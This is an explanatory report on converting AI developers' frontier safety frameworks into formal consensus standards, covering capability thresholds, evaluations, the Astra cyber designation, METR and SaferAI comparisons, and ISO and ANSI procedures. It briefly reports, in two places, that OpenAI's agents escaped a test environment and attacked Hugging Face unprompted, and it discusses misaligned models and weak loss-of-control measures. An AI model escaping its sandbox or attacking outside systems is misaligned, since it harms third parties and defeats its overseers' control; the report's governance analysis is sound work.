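# Turning AI developers' frontier safety frameworks into consensus standards

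## What frontier safety frameworks and consensus standards are

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its most capable models. The developer lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for, the safeguards it will add if a model has them, and the people who decide whether work on the model goes ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a number of other developers have each published one. A consensus standard is a document of rules or guidance that interested parties have agreed on through a formal procedure and that a recognised body has approved. Such standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers and how companies manage information security.

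A company writes its framework alone and can rewrite it, whereas a standard belongs to a committee, and outsiders can check any company's conduct against it. At least one developer has suggested bringing the two together. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), suggests that in the shorter term, standards-setting organisations and auditors might review developers' safety arguments and enforce quality by voluntary means.

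### The parts of a framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is convenient to examine part by part because it roughly follows the order in which the company handles a model.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. That minimum is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. The company calls this a "Critical Capability Level". It has defined such levels for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for large-scale manipulation. It has also defined them for machine learning research, because a model that speeds up AI development could leave society less able to manage AI risks in general. In April 2026 the company added a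 lower level, the "Tracked Capability Level", for harm that it classes as significant but not severe.

The next step is an evaluation, which tests whether a model's capabilities have reached a threshold. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. The company also sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may cross the real threshold before the next assessment. Its testers try to give the model the tools and computing time that a determined user would. This effort to bring out a model's full capability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. However, the company can release a model to a small group of trusted testers without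 a full assessment if the responsible internal body accepts the risk.

When a model sets off an alert, the company analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model freely. Deployment measures, such as safety training and monitoring, make it harder for people to get the released product to use the dangerous capability. Google DeepMind may choose the particular measures only when a model reaches the level, based on the threats at that time, rather than committing to a full list in advance.

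Google DeepMind then decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. A model below every threshold counts as acceptable by default. The company may still release a model above a misuse threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, the record of past incidents, and what other publicly available models can already do. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, the company considers that its own release probably adds little risk. The security condition also allows the company to use its judgment. The weights need the recommended level of protection, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". For a model at a critical level, the company also prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. An outsider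 could follow all of these steps and still be unable to predict the decision.

The last part is disclosure. Anthropic, for example, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. The report covers the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards in place, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic removes sensitive passages from the public version but discloses each removal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, presents its case on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, as eight numbered claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Assessing such claims takes expert judgment, so an auditor could not simply check them off a list.

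### One model, August to November 2026

OpenAI's framework has similar parts under different names, and the company has publicly applied several of them to its Astra model. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of capability that could bring severe harm, including cybersecurity, where one of the thresholds is "Critical". On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold. It had come to this view the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessment.

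"Cannot rule out" left open whether the model had met the threshold, so OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering evidence and running more evaluations. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unreported security holes and work out attacks on them, even against a range of well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. OpenAI had never before placed a model at this level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

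In between, on August 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One reason was Astra. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November OpenAI had added new steps. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

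The framework seems to have made a difference here. It gave OpenAI a reason to speak publicly within a day of reaching an uncomfortable conclusion, and it tied that conclusion to extra safeguards. But OpenAI made the determination at each stage and was free to change the definitions during the assessment. It does not appear to have used that freedom to treat Astra leniently, since it assigned the model the more demanding level. Still, nobody outside the company had a fixed text to check its determinations against.

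### From one policy to twelve

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt one when it published version 1.0 of its framework on May 17, 2024.

Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more had joined by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that frontier developers fund, matched the eight commitments to the parts of a framework in Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The signatories undertook to do the following:

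- assess the risks of their models and set thresholds for them, with input from trusted actors such as their home governments;
- say what safeguards they will apply, and restrict development or release if the safeguards fall short;
- keep improving their ability to do all this;
- set up internal accountability and be open about how they carry out the framework, including what part outsiders play, if any.

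The commitments were voluntary, and each signatory wrote its own framework to meet them. These frameworks differ a good deal. By March 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR counted how many of these contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 |
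| Internal or external accountability | 10 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

The only element all twelve policies share is a provision for the company to change the policy. Conditions for stopping are much less common than one might expect from the Seoul text. When only a handful of frameworks existed, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that all of them contained a commitment to restrict development and deployment if safeguards were not ready. As more companies joined, the frameworks had less in common. Some of the newer documents address largely different subjects. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination, with its business customers in mind, and has no capability threshold by METR's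 count. METR's later edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision and still lists the same twelve companies.

The three best-known frameworks have kept changing. Anthropic's current version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. It is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth in 2026. In February's rewrite, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and in doing so dropped an earlier pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* listed version 3.1, dated April 17, as its latest version in late July 2026. OpenAI's version 2, dated April 15, 2025, still seems to be its latest published version, although a rewrite has been under way since August.

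On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, but the second document has its own risk tiers and amendment procedure. Anyone codifying "OpenAI's framework" would have to read both.

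### What makes a document a consensus standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary issued jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under this definition, a standard is a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. It provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use, with the aim of achieving the best degree of order in a given context. A company's framework provides rules that the company uses repeatedly, but it is not established by consensus or approved by a recognised body.

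Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process has to try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but unanimity is not necessary. If one developer objects to a clause on outside testing, for example, the committee has to hear the objection and try to resolve it. The committee can still go ahead if the developer gives way, or if it concludes that the objection does not come from an important part of the interests concerned. That conclusion may be hard to reach with so few companies at the frontier, so a single large developer could have considerable power to delay a standard.

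The Frontier Model Forum describes its list of components as "a preliminary consensus among member firms", meaning agreement among developers. Consensus under Guide 2 would also involve the customers, governments, researchers and members of the public whom the document affects.

The drafting rules of ISO and IEC give certain verbs a fixed meaning. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which it can leave aside and still claim conformity. "May" gives permission. Existing frameworks do not follow this usage, so turning them into standards requires choices that developers could leave open. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months would convert easily into a requirement that a developer shall publish a report at least every six months, and compliance would be simple to check. Google DeepMind's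 statement that it may run its early warning tests more often if progress speeds up is a permission, so a company would conform whether or not it ran more tests. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic writes that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Under ISO's rules, that would be only a recommendation. Changing "should" to "shall" would make it a requirement, but an auditor would then have to judge what counts as a strong argument.

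A committee can also choose among kinds of document with different weight:

- An International Standard carries the fullest agreement. It can contain requirements, though some consist only of guidance.
- A Technical Specification can contain requirements too. Committees use it when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet get agreement on a full standard, and they are supposed to review it within three years.
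- A Technical Report is purely informative. It might survey current practice, much as METR's comparison does, and no company can conform to it or fall short of it.

A headline about a new "AI safety standard" could therefore refer to a document with demanding requirements or one with none.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A standard gains force when someone other than its publisher attaches consequences to whether companies follow it. Publication alone does not oblige anyone to comply. ISO, for example, does not enforce its standards, and it leaves the certification of companies to independent bodies.

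Legislators can write a law that requires compliance with a named standard. They can also make following a standard the easier way to comply with a law. The European Union does this with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. It can choose another way to comply, but then it has to show compliance itself.

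Contracts can make a standard binding without legislation. A bank or a government department can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier conforms to the standard, and an insurer can make conformity a condition of cover. The supplier has then made a promise to a party that can sue if it is broken.

The third way is through audit. Once a company claims conformity, an auditor can compare its conduct with each requirement and grant or withhold a certificate, and a false claim can expose the company to action for misleading its customers. The wording of the claim matters, because a company can say it is aligned with a standard without the outside check that a certificate of conformity requires. In its October 2024 security plans, for example, Anthropic said it intended to follow a risk-based approach "aligned with" ISO 27001, the widely used standard on information security management (Anthropic,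 2026).

### What changes when a policy becomes a standard

When a framework becomes a consensus standard, a committee decides on amendments instead of the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month limit. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests of lower quality. That may well have been the right change, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, but the company that missed the deadline was also the one that changed it. Under a standard, an auditor would have recorded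 the delay as a failure to conform, and the deadline would have stood until a committee agreed on a new one.

Consensus makes standards slower to correct. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A committee that has to hear every interested party would be unlikely to make two corrections in four months. If it had adopted the February wording, companies might have had to follow that definition for years after Anthropic abandoned it.

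Turning a framework into a standard also changes who has the right to check a developer's compliance. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its own main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were sound. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it or when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment, since no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. Google DeepMind's arrangements look weaker still in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary that says the company relies on internal judgement with limited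 external accountability.

With a standard, the text would no longer belong to the company being assessed. The developer, its customers, or an independent body could all check compliance against the same clauses. Such checks are called conformity assessment, and they would be only as good as the clauses. If a requirement referred to "an acceptable level of risk", an auditor would have to rely on the developer's idea of acceptable or supply their own, and METR notes that there is no consensus on what the phrase means.

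Finally, more than one company can adopt a standard, which developers have their own reasons to want. Google DeepMind points out that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A shared standard would give all developers the same requirements, and a new entrant could adopt it instead of writing its own framework. But it would cover only developers that claim to conform. One that makes no such claim, and whose customers never ask for one, would not be covered until a legislature intervened.

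## Deciding which practices are ready to codify

A committee can consider a framework's practices one by one, such as securing model weights or publishing test results, and decide how firmly to word each of them. The decision depends largely on whether developers already do roughly the same thing and on how well anyone can measure the practice. Existing practice matters because the committee works by consensus, and members will resist a clause that few of them could meet. Measurement can be difficult even when a practice is common. An auditor may be able to confirm that a company tested its safeguards, for example, without being able to tell whether they work.

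Where developers agree on a practice and its results can be measured well, the committee can write a requirement. Where they agree but measurement is poor, it can recommend the practice or require only a procedure, such as testing safeguards and recording the results, without setting a pass mark. Where developers disagree and nobody can measure the results, a technical report can describe the options. Where practices differ but are easy to check, as with how often developers report, the committee can negotiate a common rule.

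### Frameworks beside existing risk standards

The committee would have older standards to build on. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with four ISO and IEC documents:

- ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management for any organisation;
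- ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI;
- ISO/IEC Guide 51, which tells the writers of standards how to deal with safety;
- ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices.

The frameworks and the standards have much the same outline. Both give named people responsibility for risk, provide for updates, and move from analysing a risk to comparing it with a criterion and acting on the result. Some of the details also match. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer draw on the risk analysis of a similar device, and Meta and Anthropic compare new models with earlier ones. But the manufacturer has to work out systematically how differences between the devices could affect the hazards, and Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the AI developers do the same.

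The documents differ more in their methods. The standards describe a procedure for finding risks, while a framework usually starts from a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The standards base their criteria on the severity and likelihood of an outcome, while most frameworks base theirs on what a model can do. Aviation, for instance, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, and no framework has a comparable figure. They also use terms differently. In ISO's terms, "risk evaluation" means comparing the results of an analysis with the criteria, whereas AI developers use "evaluation" for the tests that feed into the analysis.

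The frameworks go further than the standards on some subjects. Ziosi and colleagues found that some frameworks include channels for reporting serious incidents, a subject that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. The standards rarely provide for testing by outsiders or for early indicators that trigger deeper tests. They also contain little on safeguards specific to AI, such as releasing a model in stages.

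Ziosi and colleagues conclude that future standards should combine developers' frameworks with the existing standards. They do not name a standard to amend, but their advice follows the ISO stages from start to finish, so in practice it amounts to extending the existing standards. They argue that each side supplies what the other lacks. Developers often leave out how they define risk, why they chose a threshold and what a test result implies about the likelihood of harm, and the standards have established ways of requiring all of this. But the standards are abstract and were written for systems with a specific use. They also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC's review periods run from three to twelve years.

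Extending existing ISO standards would save a committee from inventing its own terms, but it would still have to choose among ISO's definitions. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while ISO 14971, the medical device standard, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The ISO 14971 definition seems to be a better fit for disasters that would mostly harm people outside the company.

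The case for extending the ISO standards to frontier AI is weakest on likelihood. Engineers in older industries can often estimate likelihood from records of how components have failed. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on thresholds notes that estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that the existing numbers often come from consulting experts. If a standard required developers to determine likelihood, they would produce figures, but an auditor would have little to check them against. The stages and vocabulary of the ISO standards therefore look easier to carry over than their method of calculating risk.

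### Shared elements and actual commitments

METR's comparison of the twelve published frameworks is the best evidence of where developers agree. In its December 2025 edition, METR found deployment safeguards and some form of accountability in all twelve, up from eleven and ten respectively in the March edition. Nine frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, each up one from March. The other five counts were unchanged, although METR had added Meta to the list for the timing of evaluations and removed xAI. The count for halting development may now be too high, since it includes Anthropic, which two months later dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally.

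A high count means that a clause on the subject would surprise nobody. It is weak evidence that the practice works, partly because the companies did not arrive at these elements independently. Most of them had signed the Seoul commitments, which asked for many of the same things. METR also took its list of elements from the first three frameworks and then looked for them in the later nine. METR (2025) has since released an example framework into the public domain, with wording that draws partly on the common elements. A company could copy it and raise the count without changing its practices. METR warns in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its index of the published documents, that listing a policy does not mean endorsing its substance.

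A framework can also mention a practice without committing the company to much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the same twelve companies but graded how much each framework commits the company to. The team, from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, used 65 criteria adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. On each criterion a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero meant that the framework did not mention the subject, and 50 meant a structured approach with important gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

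The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be, and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally towards the total. Risk identification covers finding risks and working out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and where it sets its thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and how they are monitored, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who provides oversight.

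Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best text any of the twelve companies had written on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
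| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The medians are close together, so the highest score in each dimension is probably more useful to a drafter, because it shows whether any company has written detailed text that a committee could adapt. Governance is the strongest dimension by this measure. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, but Anthropic scored 75 per cent, so a model clause exists even though few companies have one like it.

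Risk analysis and evaluation is the weakest area. No company stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity, and eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on numerical thresholds. OpenAI had one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. The existing frameworks do not contain the material a committee would need to write a good clause on acceptable risk.

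The scores show that an element METR counts as shared can contain very little. METR includes xAI among the eleven companies with weight security, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI zero for its security measures because its framework refers only to "appropriate information security standards" without describing them. Amazon, also among the eleven, scored 74 per cent for nearly three pages of detail that name particular encryption standards. METR counts all twelve companies as having deployment safeguards, but none scored above 40 per cent for them. No company set a measurable target, such as a maximum rate at which attackers can trick the model into ignoring its safety training.

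The scores measure only what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well with thresholds set too high to catch anything. Companies also may not follow what they wrote. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The rankings are fragile too. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42, the Emirati company in third place, write its framework. The assessment also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

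SaferAI staff also co-wrote the Oxford memo, and both works judge frameworks largely by the practices of established risk management. Their agreement that developers fail to connect thresholds to risk is therefore slightly weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, but the developers' own association says much the same.

### What the developers treat as settled

The Frontier Model Forum issued five technical reports between April 2025 and February 2026, according to its *Publications*. They cover capability assessments, thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and cyber risks. When it introduced the series, the Forum described a growing consensus on the high-level structure of frameworks but significant variation in how companies carry them out. It said one purpose of the series was to support the development of standards.

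The Frontier Model Forum's reports present the main risk domains as close to settled. Every member's framework covers at least two of three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour. The Forum also describes a common sequence of two thresholds. The first is a capability threshold, and the second determines whether the company, with safeguards in place, can release the model or train it further. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common ways of assessing a model: comparing it with earlier models, testing it for the skills whose absence holds attackers back, and simulating large parts of an attack.

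In its report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum finds an emerging consensus on two thresholds. The first is an AI system that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second is one that can complete an attack without human involvement. The members' wording varies more than this suggests. Amazon's threshold is based on a moderately skilled attacker, Microsoft's highest level includes help for a low-skilled one, and one of Meta's thresholds covers large-scale fraud. A committee drafting a cyber clause would have to pick one of these or write its own, because there is no single industry wording to adopt.

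Most of the unsettled questions are about amounts. The Frontier Model Forum says that there is no agreed meaning of "significant" help and that developers have yet to settle how much evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Its report on capability assessments finds no established method for estimating real-world risk from even the most realistic test results, and gives no detailed guidance on when a capability is worrying enough to need more safeguards. The Forum thinks that developers cannot decide among themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that the question needs wider public debate.

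Developers use different baselines to measure added risk. In the versions that the Forum and METR examined, Anthropic's initial assessment compared a model with what people could do in 2023. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons used the tools available in 2021. Microsoft compared a model with what is available now, including other companies' openly released models. The same model could therefore be judged to add much more risk under one baseline than under another. A fixed baseline is easier to audit, but it can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline avoids that problem, but many small increases can add up to a large one without any single model crossing a threshold.

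The Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies that a standard would bind. They have an interest in presenting their common practice as good practice, so a committee should probably discount their claims of consensus somewhat. Their admissions of what they cannot yet measure are more persuasive. The Forum is also cautious about outside checks, which its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes as something to use "where appropriate". Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* still lists standard evaluation protocols and methods for testing safeguards as aims, which suggests that drafters cannot yet borrow either from the industry.

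### Sorting the practices

In most practices, only some parts are ready to become requirements. The forms in the last column are inferences from the evidence in the two columns before it.

| Practice | Agreement among developers | Quality of measurement | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | High on the main domains, low on how to find new risks | Good for checking that a company assessed a listed domain, very poor for unknown risks | Requirement to assess listed domains and explain exclusions; technical report on finding new risks |
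| Thresholds | Moderate: 9 of 12 frameworks have them, with different wording and baselines | Poor: mostly qualitative, with no agreed link to risk | Requirement to set and justify thresholds in advance; recommendation on their level |
| Evaluations | Moderate: 9 of 12 cover timing, 7 of 12 elicitation | Fair for capabilities, poor for the resulting risk | Requirement to test at set points and record the method; recommendation on the choice of tests; technical report on estimating risk |
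| Weight security | High: 11 of 12, with very uneven detail | Fairly good for individual controls, weaker for resistance to the strongest attackers | Requirement |
| Deployment safeguards | High: 12 of 12, with few firm details | Poor: no measurable targets | Requirement to test safeguards and report the results; recommendation on particular measures |
| Governance | High in principle: 12 of 12 have some accountability, but few describe independent checks | Good for roles and records, poor for whether staff can really challenge a decision | Requirement |
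| Disclosure | High on publishing something, low on how much | Good for whether and when a company publishes, poor for what it leaves out | Requirement on contents, timing and redactions |

Agreement among developers is not enough to make a practice ready to codify. Nearly every developer has both weight security and deployment safeguards, but an auditor can inspect encryption and access controls against existing security standards, and nothing similar exists for a model's refusals. A committee could therefore require specific security controls fairly soon, but little more than honest testing of safeguards until someone develops a reliable measure. A list of security controls still would not prove that a company could keep out a hostile state. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10 per cent or less for showing that their security measures meet their own thresholds.

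Governance practices could be codified sooner than current practice suggests. ISO 31000 already places responsibility with top management and separates it from oversight, so the committee could adopt a tested arrangement. Developers could reasonably object that their corporate structures differ. Google builds frontier models alongside many other products, while Anthropic does little else, and Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on adapting responsibilities to such differences. The committee could address this by requiring that someone outside the development team has the authority to stop a release, while letting each company choose that person's job title.

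For thresholds, the evidence supports little more than a procedural requirement. Before testing, each developer would have to write down its threshold, its baseline, its reasons and the results that would make it stop. Meta already links its risk levels to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. This requirement would let an auditor catch a company that moved its threshold after seeing the results, though a company could still set its threshold too high at the start. The larger problem is that thresholds are hard to measure, and wording alone may not solve it.

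A standard should recommend, but not require, that developers set their whole test plan in advance. Some already do this to avoid choosing the analysis that suits them, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only once it is running. A recommendation would leave them room to correct such flaws, especially if it included recording each change.

A serious drawback of sorting by readiness is that it favours whatever is easy to check. Measures against loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, had a median score of 6 per cent in the SaferAI study, the lowest for any kind of safeguard. By the tests of agreement and measurement, they belong in a technical report. Yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, so a standard with no binding requirements on loss of control would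 have an obvious gap. The committee could at least require each developer to state which measures it relies on and what must be true for them to work. Of the twelve companies, only Google DeepMind explicitly acknowledged that its measures depend on such assumptions, and it did not state what they were.

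## Drafting in a formal standards body

Formal standards bodies have begun work that could turn parts of the frameworks into a standard. In the United States, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) has a project on frontier AI risk. SC 42, the international subcommittee that writes AI standards jointly for ISO and IEC, is exploring a broader document on AI safety. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also begun writing first drafts of AI standards, which it plans to hand to a standards body to finish.

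### The INCITS project on frontier AI

The INCITS project is numbered 594202x and titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". In the numbering used by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), "202x" stands in for the year until a standard has one. ANSI published a call for participants on June 16, 2026, in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). ANSI accredits standards developers such as INCITS and approves their finished documents as American National Standards, but it does not write standards itself.

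The project covers the most advanced general-purpose AI systems and the whole cycle of managing their risks. ANSI gives advanced cyber and biological threats as examples, which are among the domains developers already agree on. The announcement does not mention models that act against their developer's intentions, although the committee could still include them. The word "framework" in the title leaves open whether the document will contain requirements or only guidance.

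The announcement names neither the proposer nor the drafters. Rohit Israni, the founder of a company called CertientAI, chairs the INCITS committee on AI. The Frontier Model Forum is visibly involved, since its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in the announcement and moderated a public session on it in July. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), the draft agenda for that day, describes the framework as "drawing on the risk management processes published by leading developers". The companies' own documents therefore seem to be the starting material, which saves time but means that anyone who wants something stricter has to argue for a change to the text.

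The agenda also calls the framework "newly approved", as does ANSI (2026) in a June 22 preview of the event. On June 16, however, ANSI had written that the new effort "will develop" the framework, so INCITS had probably approved the project and not a finished text.

An American National Standard goes through a series of public steps, most of which are visible in ANSI's *Standards Action* (2026), a weekly bulletin:

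1. The developer files a project notice that explains why the standard is needed and whom it affects.
2. Interested parties have 30 days from publication of the notice to contact the developer.
3. A consensus body, the group whose members will vote, works on the draft.
4. ANSI announces the draft for public comment. Commenters write to the developer, identify the section they object to and suggest other wording where they can.
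5. The consensus body tries to resolve the objections and votes. Anyone who thinks it broke the rules can appeal.
6. ANSI approves the standard.

During the public comment stage, outsiders can ask the committee to change a particular "should" to "shall", and the committee has to consider the request. INCITS 594202x appears to have had no draft for comment and no ballot by December 2026, so it is probably still being drafted.

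The July 29 session in Denver gives the best indication of what the drafters are discussing. Meserole's panel consisted of Jesse Dunietz of NIST, Kim Lucy of Microsoft and Deepika Raman of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley. According to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), the morning's discussions showed that risk assessment is a well-established practice and that much of the work is fitting AI into governance systems that organisations already use. Ziosi and colleagues similarly advise combining the frameworks with existing standards.

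Speakers also discussed how capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out how an attacker might cause harm) can substitute for data that nobody has yet. This is practical because a committee cannot wait for a record of catastrophes. However, a standard built this way would not establish how thresholds relate to actual risk, which is part of the area where the SaferAI study found the frameworks weakest.

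Drafters also have to decide how specific to make the requirements. A clause that names a particular test may be out of date within a year, while one that calls for "appropriate testing" could last for decades but give an auditor little to check. Drafters could partly solve this by putting lasting duties in the main text and naming tests in an annex that is easier to amend.

The speakers also discussed conformity assessment for systems that developers keep updating and retraining. Unlike a pressure valve, which has a fixed design, a model may change after it is certified, so the certificate may no longer describe it. One solution is to certify the developer's procedures rather than the model. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard on AI management systems, already works this way, although good procedures do not guarantee a safe model.

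### The stages in SC 42

SC 42's voting members are national standards bodies with one vote each, so companies and researchers take part through national delegations. The US member is ANSI, which describes itself as the official US representative to ISO and, through a national committee, to IEC. The INCITS committee on AI prepares the US position for SC 42, so many of the same people can work on both the American and the international text.

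The ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook that the two organisations share, set out the route from an idea to an International Standard:

1. **Preliminary stage.** The subcommittee adds a preliminary work item to its programme by a simple majority. It can explore the subject without committing itself to a standard, but the item lapses if it does not advance within three years.
2. **Proposal stage.** Members vote on a formal proposal. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote have to approve it, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five have to promise experts.
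3. **Preparatory stage.** A working group of those experts writes a working draft.
4. **Committee stage.** Members comment on a committee draft, and the working group revises it until the leadership judges that there is consensus.
5. **Enquiry stage.** National bodies vote for twelve weeks on a Draft International Standard and send in comments.
6. **Approval stage.** National bodies vote yes or no on a final draft for eight weeks. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.
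7. **Publication.**

Participating members are the countries that have committed to contribute and vote. A draft passes the enquiry vote if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those of other national bodies, are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do votes against without technical reasons.

Suppose that 34 countries respond to a draft on frontier AI:

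| | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Other national bodies | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 9 | 2 |

Of the 28 participating members that cast a vote, 20 (71 per cent) are in favour, so the draft meets the two-thirds condition. It still fails, because 9 of the 32 votes cast (28 per cent) are against, more than the one-quarter allowed. If one opponent switched to voting in favour, 8 of 32 would be against, exactly a quarter, and the draft would pass. If that opponent abstained instead, 8 of 31 would be against, and the draft would still fail. If a second opponent also abstained, 7 of 30 would be against, and the draft would pass.

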